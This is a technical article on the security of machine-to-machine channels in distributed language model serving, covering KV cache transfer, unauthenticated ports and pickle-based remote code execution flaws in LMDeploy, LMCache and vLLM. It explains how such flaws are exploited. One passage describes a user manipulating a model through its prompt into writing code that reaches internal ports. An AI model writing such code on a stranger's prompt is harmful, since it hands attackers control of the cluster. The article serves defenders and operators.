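# Security of communication between machines in distributed language model serving

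## What do the machines in a serving cluster send each other?

Distributed language model serving runs one large language model on several machines, called nodes, that answer requests together. The serving engine is the software that loads the model onto accelerators and answers the requests. Widely used engines include vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. The accelerators are usually graphics processors (GPUs), commonly eight to a node. Even for a short answer, the nodes exchange a lot of data: commands, network addresses, intermediate results of the model's arithmetic, and a large amount of stored state about the user's prompt. Most of this traffic is neither authenticated nor encrypted by default, so its safety depends on who can reach the network.

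Since 2024, security researchers have found a series of flaws in these channels. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a flaw's number in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The harm a flaw can do depends on what the channel carries and which machines listen on it. The easiest way to see this is to follow one request.

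### One request, from prompt to reply

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It answers in two phases. In prefill, the engine runs the whole prompt through the model at once and produces the first output token. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. At every layer, attention (the operation that lets a token use information from the tokens before it) uses a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token. The engine stores these vectors in the KV cache so it does not have to recompute them at every step.

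In vLLM, a request first reaches the API server, a process that accepts HTTP requests, turns text into tokens and later streams the reply back. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, the API server uses the messaging library ZeroMQ to communicate with an engine core process. The engine core runs the scheduler, which picks the requests for the next step, manages the KV cache and dispatches work to worker processes, one per GPU. A server that splits one model over four GPUs runs six processes. One that runs four copies of the model on eight GPUs has 17: four API servers, four engine cores, eight workers and a coordinator. Serving is therefore distributed across processes even on one machine, and these processes send much the same messages over the network when they run on different nodes.

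Larger installations also put prefill and decode on different nodes, which is called disaggregated serving. They separate the two phases because prefill saturates the arithmetic units, while decode is limited by memory bandwidth. Each new token requires reading all the weights and the stored attention state (the KV cache) again (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, *LLMs in Cloud*, 2026). On shared hardware, one user's long prompt can hold up everyone else's decoding. Hao AI Lab, which developed the early disaggregated system DistServe, says almost all production-grade serving frameworks now support some form of the split. Disaggregation requires sending the KV cache from the prefill node to the decode node. *Prefill-as-a-Service*, discussed below, treats this transfer as the design's main drawback.

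Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for coordinating several engines, shows the full path. By the account in NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Serving* guide, a request goes through these steps:

1. The client sends a prompt to the front end, which preprocesses it and passes it to a router.
2. The router picks a prefill worker, either by simple load balancing or by weighing load against how much of the prompt's cache each worker already holds.
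3. The prefill worker computes the KV cache and returns transfer metadata, a small description of how to fetch it.
4. The router picks a decode worker and sends it the request together with the metadata.
5. The decode worker contacts the prefill worker, and the cache moves directly from one GPU's memory to the other's.
6. The decode worker generates tokens and streams them through the front end to the client.

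The metadata in step 3 differs by engine. SGLang supplies a host, a port and a room number at which the two workers meet. vLLM supplies cache block identifiers and the connection details of the worker that holds those blocks. TensorRT-LLM supplies its own internal metadata, serialised from objects in memory into a string of bytes. With SGLang and vLLM, the decode worker therefore connects to an address it received in a message. The example script in vLLM's *Expert Parallel Deployment* guide has no router. The client receives the remote host, port and block numbers in the prefill node's reply and copies them into the body of its request to the decode node.

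vLLM's connector for NIXL, NVIDIA's library for moving inference data, lets the decode node pull the blocks. The two workers first perform a handshake over a separate side channel, on port 5600 unless the operator changes it, as vLLM's *NixlConnector Usage Guide* sets out. The prefill node then holds the finished blocks on a 30-second lease. Periodic heartbeats extend the lease while the request waits in the decode node's queue, and the prefill node frees the blocks if neither a heartbeat nor a notice of reading arrives in time. An optional mode for multi-turn conversations adds reads in the opposite direction. The prefill node fetches the cache of earlier turns from the decode node, so each of the two machines opens part of its memory to the other.

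Meta's system orders the steps differently, as engineers from Meta and vLLM described in September 2025 on the blog of PyTorch, the machine learning framework on which many engines build. The request arrives at the decode host, whose proxy forwards it to a prefill host. The proxy also opens several parallel TCP streams to fetch the cache, because a single stream could not use the link's full bandwidth. The prefill host sends the cache layer by layer as it finishes them. To save time, the proxy returns the first token to the client immediately, while the engine works on the second.

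The cache may also pass through intermediate storage on its way between nodes. *SmartGen* (2026) describes Mooncake, a serving system built around the KV cache, as running prefill and decode as two separate clusters and placing caches in a pool of ordinary processor memory. LMCache, an open-source caching layer for vLLM and SGLang, can keep caches in processor memory, on local or remote disks, or in the database Redis. *LMCache* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a central controller that records which instance holds the cache for which tokens. An instance that lacks part of a cache can query the controller and fetch that part from a peer. A prompt's cache may therefore stay for some time on machines that had no part in answering the prompt. The sending and receiving nodes can also run different engines, as in a pairing announced by vLLM (2026) in which vLLM does the prefill and TileRT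 does the decoding.

### The size of the cache

The amount of data in step 5 follows from the shape of the model. For each token, every layer stores one key and one value vector per key-value head (a head is one of several attention computations that run side by side). With L layers, h key-value heads, vectors of d numbers each, and b bytes per number, a prompt of s tokens takes

KV cache size = 2 × L × h × d × b × s bytes,

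where the 2 stands for key and value. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and its 16-bit values take 2 bytes each. One token's cache is therefore 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB. A prompt of 8,000 tokens, roughly a long article, gives about 2.6 GB. A 400 Gb/s link carries 50 GB per second at best and needs about 52 ms for it.

Real transfers are slower, and how much slower depends on the software. Yoon and Yu (2026) measured 32.5 GB/s over 400 Gb/s InfiniBand, a fast type of data-centre network, in *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving*. Liu and colleagues report that older methods based on PyTorch's own serialisation typically moved less than 1 GB/s. They also cite measurements of 4 GB/s with 64 KB messages and 49 GB/s with 16 MB messages. The speed of small messages matters because vLLM stores the cache in small pages,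 each holding 16 tokens for one layer. In the example model, each page is 64 KiB, and the 8,000-token prompt fills 40,000 of them.

| Way of moving the 2.6 GB | Rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s link at its full rate | 50 GB/s | 52 ms |
| InfiniBand, as Yoon and Yu measured it | 32.5 GB/s | 81 ms |
| Messages of 64 KB, at the rate Liu and colleagues cite | 4 GB/s | 0.66 s |
| PyTorch serialisation | under 1 GB/s | over 2.6 s |

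These times assume one link. A model spread over four GPUs, each with its own network card, can divide them by about four.

An added step that touched every byte at 5 GB/s, such as a copy, a conversion or a check, would alone take half a second, ten times as long as the ideal transfer in the table. Engines therefore send the cache as raw memory, gather small pages into larger pieces (LMCache uses 256 tokens by default) and avoid intermediate copies. They also try to overlap the transfer with computation. Mooncake, for example, streams each layer's cache during prefill. vLLM's NIXL connector instead pulls the cache after prefill, which according to Yoon and Yu adds the whole transfer time to the user's wait for the first token.

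Hiding the transfer works less well for coding agents, programs in which a model repeatedly reads tool results and continues. In a trace of 4,300 coding-agent sessions that Yoon and Yu use, the median step had a context of 66,700 tokens and only 1,100 new ones. If the decode node does not already hold the earlier context, about 22 GB must move, although the prefill node computes very little. For four H100 GPUs, each with half of a 400 Gb/s link, Yoon and Yu estimate that the transfer adds 67 ms before the first token of the median step.

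Recent models have smaller caches. Llama 3.1 70B needs 1.3 GB for 4,000 tokens. For the same length, *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) gives 0.27 GB for models of the Kimi K2 class, 0.15 GB for gpt-oss-120b and 0.12 GB for Qwen3.5-397B. Smaller caches reduce the data sent for a request of a given length, but not necessarily the total traffic on the link, since the same hardware can then take more requests and longer ones. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that a single MiniMax-M2.5 instance produces roughly 60 Gb/s of cache for 32,000-token requests.

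Metadata such as addresses and block numbers takes up only a few kilobytes for such a prompt, so verifying who sent it takes microseconds.

### What the forms of parallelism send

The cache transfer happens once per request or once per turn. Engines also split the model itself, which produces traffic at every token. There are four common ways to split it, and large deployments combine them.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weight matrices across the GPUs. Each GPU then holds only a partial sum, so the group performs an all-reduce, which adds the partial sums and gives every GPU the total. Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference*, counted these operations in vLLM for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Each pass through the model took 65 all-reduces, two per layer and one for the input embedding.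 With a 128-token prompt and a 128-token answer, there were 65 all-reduces of 1 MB each during prefill and 8,255 of 8 KB each during decode. By the same rule, an 80-layer model would need 161 per token.

These many small exchanges take much longer on a slower network. When Xu and colleagues went from four GPUs in one node to eight GPUs in two nodes with a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the time per output token rose from about 0.86 ms to 11.56 ms. The usual advice, which vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* guide also gives, is to use tensor parallelism inside a node and pipeline parallelism between nodes. However, with Llama-2-13B on eight GPUs in two nodes, Xu and colleagues got their best latency from tensor parallelism across all eight.

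Pipeline parallelism assigns whole layers to different GPUs. Each stage sends its activations, the intermediate vectors its last layer produced, only to the next stage. In the same measurements, a two-stage pipeline made two sends per pass, or 254 during decode, and a four-stage pipeline made 762. Pipeline parallelism moves far less data than tensor parallelism, but its GPUs have to wait for one another.

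Data parallelism runs complete copies of the model on separate batches of requests. The copies must synchronise their gradients during training, but inference has no gradients, so *RPEG* (2026) sets the term for this synchronisation to zero. Copies of an ordinary dense model, in which every token uses all the weights, don't need to send each other anything while they answer. They communicate only with the front end, which sends them requests and receives tokens back.

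In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a routing function picks a few of them for each token. Expert parallelism spreads the experts over the GPUs. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) describes the communication this requires. A dispatch step sends each token's vector to the GPUs that hold its experts, the experts process it, and a combine step returns the weighted results to the GPU where the token started. Any GPU may have to send data to any other, and the amount depends on the text. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 58 such layers, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) counts 116 of these dispatch and combine steps per pass.

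vLLM's default method is blunter. It gives every GPU in the group the vectors of all tokens, whether or not the GPU holds a relevant expert. *INC-MoE* (2026) works out that for 64 experts, 8 chosen per token and 4 GPUs, this sends only about 9% more data than an ideal selective exchange. A side effect is that each GPU receives intermediate state from every request in the joint batch, including requests that arrived at other copies. The copies also lose their independence. As vLLM's *Data Parallel Deployment* guide explains, a copy with no requests of its own must run empty "dummy" passes so that the others can proceed, and a coordinator process keeps them in step.

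### Control channels and data channels

This traffic falls into two groups. A control channel carries small messages such as commands, addresses and request metadata, while a data channel carries large transfers of tensors (the arrays of numbers a model computes with) and blocks of KV cache. The two channels often run over different hardware. In the clusters that Yoon and Yu describe, requests and control messages use each machine's ordinary network card, and every GPU has a separate 400 Gb/s card for traffic to GPUs in other servers.

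ZeroMQ carries many of the control channels. It offers several kinds of socket, or connection endpoint, each with a fixed pattern of conversation:

- With request/reply sockets, one side sends a message and waits for the answer before it sends the next.
- With publish/subscribe sockets, a publisher sends each message to all current subscribers and gets no answer. vLLM's data-parallel engines publish the length of their queues to the coordinator, which publishes the figures to the front ends for load balancing, as a Chinese developer post, *内部负载均衡 (Internal Load Balancing)*, describes.
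- A router socket labels each incoming message with the identity of the connection it came from, so one process can serve many peers and answer them in any order. vLLM uses router sockets, paired with so-called dealer sockets, to feed requests to engines on several nodes.

ZeroMQ delivers bytes without interpreting them, so the sender and receiver have to agree on a format. The receiver then has to rebuild an object from the bytes, which is called deserialisation. vLLM's front end and engine core use msgpack, a compact format similar to JSON, according to the code walk-through *vLLM V1 EngineCore & IPC Architecture*. Other internal channels use pickle, Python's built-in format. Meta's engineers objected to pickle's slowness between vLLM's scheduler and its workers, because pickling a tensor could take three times as long as pickling a list of integers, and the scheduler sometimes hung as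 a result.

Before the workers can exchange tensors, they must find one another. PyTorch's torch.distributed package often uses a TCPStore for this, a small network service where processes write their addresses and settings under agreed names and read those of the others. Once the group exists, the tensors usually go through NCCL, NVIDIA's library for all-reduce and similar group operations. Between nodes, NCCL can use InfiniBand and let the network card access GPU memory directly. Where that is unavailable, it can fall back to plain TCP, which the vLLM project considers too slow for tensor parallelism across nodes.

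This kind of direct access is called remote direct memory access (RDMA). It lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. The machine that owns the memory first registers a region with its network card and obtains a key. The other machine needs the region's address and key to access it, and a handshake like the one on port 5600 is meant to provide such details. After that, no program on the owning machine examines the individual reads. NIXL and Mooncake's transfer library both build on RDMA. SGLang can use either, and TensorRT-LLM uses NIXL by default, according to NVIDIA's *KV Cache Transfer in Disaggregated Serving*.

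Control messages can also travel through gRPC and Ray. gRPC is a general framework that lets one program call functions in another over the network. vLLM can use it for inference and for commands such as pausing the engine or shutting it down. Ray is a framework for running Python programs across many machines, and vLLM can use it to start and manage workers on remote nodes.

Each of these channels appears as an open port. A port is a number that tells the operating system which program should receive an incoming connection. The bind address is the local network address on which the program listens. A program bound to 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from the same machine, while one bound to 0.0.0.0 or * accepts them on every network interface the machine has. The vLLM defaults and examples below come from its *Security* page and the guides above.

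| Channel | Address | Port |
|---|---|---|
| NIXL handshake | localhost | 5600 |
| KV cache transfer settings | 127.0.0.1 | 14579 |
| Data-parallel master | 127.0.0.1 | 29500 |
| Data-parallel commands between nodes | address of the first node | 13345 in vLLM's examples |
| gRPC | same as the HTTP server | off unless the operator sets a port |
| TCPStore | all interfaces | varies |

Three of the defaults accept only local connections. Other nodes in a cluster must be able to connect, so the operator replaces these defaults with a network address. The TCPStore listens on all interfaces by default, even when vLLM runs on a single host.

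In the forum thread *Vllm sockets usecase (criu, k8s, checkpointing)*, a user listed the 15 ports that were open after starting vLLM on one machine with a very small model. The public API listened on port 8000 on all network interfaces (0.0.0.0). Thirteen internal ports listened on a loopback address, which other machines can't reach. The remaining port, 55381, belonged to the engine core and also listened on all interfaces. According to a reply in the thread, torch.distributed had opened it, even though the server had no other node to communicate with.

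## Why can receiving a Python object run an attacker's code?

Some of the internal channels carry messages in pickle, a format built into Python. To decode a pickle, a program follows instructions that the sender wrote, which can include function calls. Anyone who can get a message to a program that decodes pickles can therefore run code of their choice on its machine, which is called remote code execution. LMDeploy, a serving engine from the InternLM project, had a flaw of this kind until August 2026, and the caching layer LMCache had one until October.

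### A pickle is a small program

Comments in Python's source code describe a pickle as a program for a simple virtual machine. The decoder executes each instruction once, in order. Most instructions add objects to the top of a stack or remove them from it. The decoder can also keep objects it will need again in a numbered list called the memo. The STOP instruction ends the program, and the object left on the stack is the result. The number 5, for example, takes two instructions, one to push the integer 5 onto the stack and one to stop.

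The pickle format has specific instructions for numbers, text, lists and other built-in types. For the thousands of other types that Python programs use, such as dates and PyTorch tensors, it stores the name of a function and the arguments for calling it. The receiver looks up the function, calls it and keeps the result as the rebuilt object. A programmer can choose this function for a class by defining `__reduce__`, a method that Python calls when it pickles an object of that class.

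Suppose a programmer writes a class whose `__reduce__` method returns the function `print` and the argument "hello". In version 3 of the format, an object of this class becomes the program below. The listing omits a version header and some instructions that only fill the memo.

| Instruction | What the decoder does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL `builtins print` | Looks up `print` in the module `builtins` | the function `print` |
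| BINUNICODE "hello" | Pushes the text | `print`, "hello" |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text in a list of arguments | `print`, ("hello") |
| REDUCE | Takes both off, calls `print` with the argument and pushes the result | None |
| STOP | Returns the top of the stack | empty |

The receiver prints "hello" at the fourth instruction, before it has finished decoding. `print` returns None, Python's empty value, so that is the object the receiver gets. The program never refers to the programmer's class, so the receiver doesn't need to have it. The sender doesn't need a class either, since any software that can write bytes can write a pickle.

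A pickle stores functions by name, without their code, as the documentation of Python's *pickle* module explains. The decoder can look up these names in any module the receiver can import. If the named module isn't loaded yet, the decoder imports it, which also runs the module's top-level code. Python's standard library includes functions that start other programs and functions that run text as Python code, so an attacker can use these without having to send any functions.

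REDUCE calls ordinary Python functions. The comments in the source code also describe the machine as having "no function calls", but that is true only in the sense that a pickle can't define and call its own routines. Other instructions can lead to calls too. For instance, if a class defines a `__setstate__` method, the decoder calls it to restore the object's saved state. A filter that rejected messages containing REDUCE would therefore leave other routes open, and it would also reject many legitimate objects, including tensors.

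Python's developers have long known about this danger. Through version 2.2, the decoder checked whether certain functions and classes were marked as safe to call. Version 2.3, released in 2003, dropped those checks. According to the source comments, nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee that loading an untrusted pickle was safe, and no use case justified the work that analysis would take. The module's documentation now opens with a warning to unpickle only trusted data. Pickle is designed to call functions, so no Python update will remove the danger. The engines made the mistake of unpickling whatever arrived on a network connection.

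### What recv_pyobj() does

Most serving engines use ZeroMQ through pyzmq, its Python library. A pyzmq socket has a plain method, `recv()`, which returns the bytes of the next message. It also has a convenience method, `recv_pyobj()`, which amounts to two lines:

```python
data = socket.recv()
obj = pickle.loads(data)
```

The function `pickle.loads()` is the decoder described above. The matching method on the sender's side, `send_pyobj()`, pickles an object and sends it. The two methods let a programmer pass almost any Python object between two processes without designing a message format, which explains much of their appeal. The name `recv_pyobj()` doesn't indicate that receiving an object may trigger a function call. According to BeyondMachines, pyzmq's developers have since added explicit warnings against using it with untrusted data.

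Checking a received object's type can't prevent this. The usual check in Python, `isinstance()`, tests whether an object belongs to a given class, so it needs a finished object. By the time `recv_pyobj()` returns one, the decoder has already executed every instruction in the message. In the example above, the check would show that None isn't the expected type, and the program could discard it, but "hello" would already be on the console.

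To stop an attacker's code from running, a check must examine the raw bytes before pickle loads them, for example by verifying a signature made with a secret key (see "How can an engine receive messages safely?"). Orca Security found that in SGLang, too, the code runs before the application validates anything, and Oligo Security traced flaws in several other engines to the same combination of ZeroMQ and pickle.

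### LMDeploy: a type check after decoding

LMDeploy can run prefill and decode on different machines. Its engines send one another short messages, including requests to free KV cache blocks that the other side no longer needs. Up to version 0.15, the code that received these requests called `recv_pyobj()` and then used `isinstance()` to check whether the result was a `DistServeCacheFreeRequest`. The official record of this flaw, CVE-2026-76850, is VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* (2026).

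The line that received the message also had a type annotation marking the variable as a `DistServeCacheFreeRequest`, but Python doesn't enforce type annotations when a program runs. The `isinstance()` test stopped the engine from treating a wrong object as a request to free cache, but it couldn't undo anything that happened during decoding.

An attacker still has to get bytes to the receiver, and LMDeploy made this easy. The engine receives the messages on a ZeroMQ PULL socket, which only takes in what a partner's PUSH socket sends. The engine opens the connection itself instead of waiting for a partner to connect, and it takes the address from the body of an HTTP request to `/distserve/p2p_connect`. Anyone who can send that request can therefore choose which machine the engine receives messages from.

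By default, neither this route nor the related `/distserve/p2p_initialize` required credentials. They were required only if the operator had started the server with API keys. Both routes belong to LMDeploy's OpenAI-compatible API server, which also accepts users' prompts, so an operator who opened that server to customers could also expose the internal set-up routes.

The direction of the connection matters for defence. HOL's *CVE-2026-76850*, a write-up for operators, reports that a later comment on the original bug report corrected this point, explaining that the port where the engine listens for ZeroMQ connections only sends messages, so an attacker can't deliver a pickle through it. A firewall that blocked incoming ZeroMQ traffic would not have prevented the attack. Blocking outgoing connections from the engine to unknown addresses would have made it harder, since the attacker would have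 needed a machine that the engine was allowed to contact.

HOL also argues that CURVE, ZeroMQ's built-in encryption and authentication, would not have been enough on its own, because the engine would have authenticated itself to whatever address the request named. This depends on how the operator distributes keys, since a connecting CURVE socket needs the public key of the machine it expects to reach. The argument would hold if the engine took that key from the same HTTP request as the address, but if the operator had installed the legitimate peers' keys beforehand, an attacker's machine could not have completed the handshake.

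The flaw affects versions from 0.9.2 up to, but not including, 0.16.0. VulnCheck scored it 9.8 on CVSS 3.1 and 9.3 on CVSS 4.0. Only installations that use disaggregated serving are vulnerable, because the receiving loop starts after the component that moves the cache accepts a connection. A researcher using the name AAtomical reported the problem in a public issue on 29 July 2026, three weeks before the fixed release came out on 19 August. The day after the release, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted in the record that a proof of concept existed and that attackers could automate the attack.

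The fix replaced `send_pyobj()` and `recv_pyobj()` with `send_json()` and `recv_json()`. The engine now decodes each message as JSON, which yields only plain values, and checks them against a schema that describes the fields a request must have. It logs and skips any message that doesn't fit, so a malformed one can't stop the receiving loop. The channel had never needed pickle, because a request to free cache fits into a few plain values.

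HOL suggested that operators who could not upgrade at once start the server with API keys, which also cover the `/distserve` routes. It advises keeping those routes off the public internet even after the upgrade, and a later flaw in LMDeploy supports this advice. In November 2026, the threat-intelligence site OffSeq described another unauthenticated route, `/distserve/connection_warmup` on LMDeploy's proxy, through which a stranger can exhaust the machine's memory. The flaw has a score of 7.5, and the affected versions include those in which JSON had already replaced pickle.

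### LMCache: pickle inside msgpack

A reviewer who searches an engine's code for `recv_pyobj()` will find channels like LMDeploy's. The flaw in LMCache was harder to see because its messages used msgpack, which is normally safe.

LMCache can run as a separate server process, in what its developers call multiprocess mode, so the KV cache survives when the serving engine crashes or restarts. However, the engine and cache then no longer share memory. *Understanding LMCache MP Mode Transfer Paths* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes how data moves between them. A pointer to GPU memory normally works only in the process that allocated the memory. CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, lets that process export a small handle, which a second process on the same machine can import to reach the same memory. The engine's worker sends LMCache such a handle, and LMCache uses it to copy the cache blocks out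 of the GPU.

The server also needs the shape, number type and layout of the tensor behind the handle. LMCache packed all of this into a Python object called `CudaIPCWrapper`. Msgpack has no built-in type for such an object, but its extension types let a sender mark a run of bytes with a small number. The receiving application supplies a function that decodes bytes with that mark. For one of these marks, LMCache's function passed the bytes to `pickle.loads()`.

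A message to the server then went through these steps:

1. The server received the message on a ZeroMQ socket, without checking who had sent it.
2. The msgpack decoder began to read the arguments.
3. At an argument with the extension mark, it called LMCache's decoding function, which ran the pickle.
4. The decoder finished the remaining arguments.
5. The server checked whether the message was of the expected type.

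The attacker's code would run in step 3. As with LMDeploy, the check came after decoding, but this was less obvious here because the receiver unpickled the data while reading an otherwise ordinary message. The outer format made no difference. A JSON message with a pickle in a text field, or a gRPC message with one in a raw bytes field, would be just as dangerous if the receiver unpickled that field. A reviewer therefore has to follow every field to the function that finally interprets it.

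The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw on 7 October 2026 as CVE-2026-105192, with a severity score of 9.8. It affects versions 0.3.9 (released in October 2025) through 0.5.5 and the release candidates for 0.5.6. By default, the server listens only on localhost (127.0.0.1). The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that JFrog's score applies to servers that an operator has bound to an address other machines can reach. If LMCache runs inside a single vLLM process, it doesn't open the port.

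Operators had good reason to change the default, since machines that share a cache must be able to connect to it. LMCache's sample configuration for Kubernetes also changed the default, making the server listen on every network interface. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running containers (programs packaged with their dependencies) across many machines. Anyone who copied the sample opened the port to every machine that could reach the node. In the official container images, the server also ran as root, the account with full administrative rights, so an attacker's code would have had those rights inside the container.

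The sample configuration did not need to listen so widely, because it starts one LMCache server on each node for the engines on that node. LMCache's *Deployment Guide* describes the current version, in which the server listens only on 127.0.0.1 and the engines connect to it there. There was even less reason to accept the vulnerable message type from other machines, because an ordinary CUDA handle works only on the machine that created it.

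LMCache also used pickle with some processors and accelerators that don't support CUDA. This hardware has no such handles, so its workers normally place the cache in memory that both processes can read. When that wasn't possible, Chen and Lin write, the worker pickled the cache blocks themselves and sent them through the ZeroMQ socket. This was the slowest route because it copied the data four times, compared with twice for the CUDA route and as little as once for shared memory. LMCache has since replaced pickle on this route with a typed format.

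The Hacker News reported on 7 October that the LMCache flaw had no fix. By 16 October, version 0.5.6 had fixed it, according to OffSeq's entry on the flaw. The new version describes each handle with plain msgpack values and accepts only listed types. The developers also bound the example deployments to localhost and stopped running the containers as root.

According to LMCache's *Request Transport* page, the server rejects the old pickled descriptions, so operators have to upgrade workers and servers together. A server that still accepted them for compatibility would have remained open to attack by anyone who sent one. The bind address still needs attention, because the quick-start command in the LMCache server's reference page makes the server listen on all interfaces.

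### Formats that carry only data

LMDeploy and LMCache replaced pickle, whose decoder can call functions named in a message, with formats in which a message can only describe values.

| Format | What a message can contain | What decoding does |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Almost any Python object, including function names and instructions to call them | Imports modules and calls functions |
| JSON | Text, numbers, true, false, null, lists and maps | Builds those values |
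| Plain msgpack | Much the same, plus raw bytes | Builds those values |
| Msgpack with extension types | The same, plus marked bytes | Runs the application's function for each mark |
| Raw tensor buffer | A number type, a shape and a block of bytes | Treats the block as numbers of that type and shape |

JSON suits small control messages but wastes space on tensors, because a number that takes two bytes in memory can take eight or more characters as text. Engines can instead send tensors as raw buffers, with a short header that specifies the type and shape.

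The receiver can check such a header before it processes the data. One page of the Llama cache described earlier holds keys and values for 16 tokens, with 8 heads and 128 numbers per head. Its shape is 2 × 16 × 8 × 128, which makes 32,768 numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 65,536 bytes, so the receiver can reject a buffer of any other length. It should also look up the number type in a fixed list, as LMCache now does, because searching a Python module for whatever type name the sender supplied would reintroduce part of what makes pickle dangerous.

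According to the documentation of Python's pickle module, decoding untrusted JSON, unlike untrusted pickle data, does not "in itself" let the sender run code. The application can still misuse the decoded value, for instance by treating text as a command or by connecting to an address that a stranger supplied, as LMDeploy did. A well-formed message can also come from the wrong sender. LMDeploy's new schema check tests whether a request to free cache has the right fields, which any machine that knows the format can supply.

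## Why do the internal channels have no authentication, and is that a flaw?

The developers of PyTorch and vLLM assume that every machine on a cluster's internal network is authorized to be there and to instruct the others. They document this assumption and rely on the operator to keep outsiders off the network. Researchers have reported the missing authentication as a vulnerability, though some of these reports were rejected. The assumption failed in different ways in two vLLM flaws published in May 2025, CVE-2025-47277 and CVE-2025-30165.

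### A network where every machine is trusted

PyTorch's *Security Policy* restricts the framework's distributed features to internal communication. These features, which include TCPStore and the RPC (remote procedure call) framework for running functions in another process, have no authorisation protocol. They send messages unencrypted, accept connections from anywhere and execute the work they receive without checking it. According to the policy, anyone with access to the network "can execute arbitrary code with the privileges of the ...". The developers don't count any of this as a vulnerability.

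They give performance as the reason, which is plausible for tensor traffic. In the measurements described earlier, a 128-token answer from an 8-billion-parameter model took 8,255 small all-reduces, so a check that added 10 microseconds to each would delay the answer by about 80 ms. The argument is much weaker for TCPStore, which processes use mainly to find one another at start-up. A check made once per connection to the store would not delay tensor traffic. It could slow the start of very large training jobs, and PyTorch's developers did rewrite the store's server with jobs of more than 1,024 processes in mind, but a group of 8 or 16 serving processes is far smaller.

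Other machine learning libraries make the same assumption. The *Security disclosure* for XGBoost, a popular library that trains decision-tree models, describes worker processes that exchange pickles without authentication and advises users to train on a secured network. Unlike most training jobs, however, a serving engine takes requests from the public, often on the same machine that has the internal ports open.

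vLLM's security guide carries PyTorch's position over to serving. It describes all communication between nodes as insecure by default and tells operators to put the nodes on an isolated network. The guide also treats a whole Ray cluster as one trust domain, meaning a set of machines and processes that may do anything to one another. This follows from Ray's own rule that any user who can connect to a cluster can run code on all of its nodes.

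When vLLM starts workers on other nodes through its RayExecutorV2 component, it copies the main process's environment variables to them, except for a few worker-specific ones and any the operator has excluded by name. Operators often keep access tokens in these variables. If an operator gives a cloud storage key only to the API server, the key still reaches the GPU nodes, where another process under the same user account may be able to read it.

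The optional gRPC interface has no authentication, authorisation or encryption either, so anyone who can reach it can use its commands. It uses the same address as the HTTP server, so if customers can reach that server, enabling gRPC also exposes the gRPC port to them unless a firewall blocks it.

vLLM checks the API key only on paths that begin with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`, so setting a key protects only part of the HTTP server. It does not check the key on commands such as `/pause`, `/abort_requests` and `/update_weights`, or on `/invocations`, which runs the model. An operator used to LMDeploy, where the key also covers the internal set-up routes, could easily assume that vLLM's key covers these paths too.

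Even a well-isolated network can contain code that an outsider controls. vLLM offers a demonstration tool, off by default, that runs model-written Python in a Docker container. The container has no network isolation unless the operator adds it. A user might manipulate the model through its prompt into writing code that can reach the torch.distributed ports, and vLLM's developers warn about this attack.

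### CVE-2025-47277: the address that only clients used

V0, vLLM's older engine, could move the KV cache between nodes with a component called PyNcclPipe. The cache went from GPU to GPU, while control messages travelled separately through a TCPStore. The developers intended operators to confine this store to a private network with the option `--kv-ip`, according to OSV's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via PyNcclPipe Communication Service* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software. The option didn't do that:

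1. The operator set `--kv-ip` to a private address of the node.
2. vLLM passed the address to PyTorch when it created the TCPStore.
3. Client processes used the address to connect to the store.
4. The process that ran the store ignored the address and listened on every interface of the machine.
5. vLLM's sending process put pickled messages into the store, and the receiving process fetched and unpickled them.

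Suppose a node had the address 10.0.0.5 on the cluster network and 203.0.113.7 on the internet. With `--kv-ip 10.0.0.5`, the store accepted connections at both addresses. Unless a firewall blocked the connection, anyone on the internet could put a pickle in the store and run code on the receiving process's machine when that process decoded it.

A researcher at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, another using the name omjeki, and Russell Bryant of the vLLM project independently reported the flaw. PyTorch's developers received a private report and decided that listening on all interfaces was intentional. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-47277*, therefore describes it as PyTorch's "default and intentional behavior".

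PyTorch's reference documentation, *Distributed communication package* (2017), requires the variable MASTER_ADDR, the address of the machine that sets up the connections, for every process except the one on that machine. A careful reader could have inferred that the server on that machine doesn't use the address to decide where to listen. But vLLM's own developers had expected the address to restrict the store, so it seems unreasonable to expect operators to have known better.

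vLLM 0.8.5 fixed the binding with a workaround. The settings in PyTorch's *TCPStore.hpp* include a port for the server but no bind address. They do, however, let the server take over a socket that the calling program has already opened. vLLM now opens the socket itself, binds it to the configured address and hands it to TCPStore. For this it has to use the store's older server code, because the newer default version didn't accept a ready-made socket when PyTorch introduced it.

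The workaround changed which machines can reach the store, but in June 2026 vLLM's code still unpickled whatever the receiving process fetched, so any machine that could connect to the private address could run code on a node. The change also applies only to stores that vLLM creates this way, so an ordinary torch.distributed group can still open a TCPStore on all interfaces.

Bryant later wrote in *[Security] Document StatelessProcessGroup security concerns*, a follow-up code change, that "upon closer inspection" the binding fix was "quite important", because the store carried pickled data. The change added warnings to vLLM's example scripts for reinforcement learning, which also depend on a user-supplied address. It also corrected two of the project's tests. They had used the machine's main network address instead of localhost, which left any developer's machine open to attack while the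 tests ran.

### CVE-2025-30165: one compromised machine takes the rest

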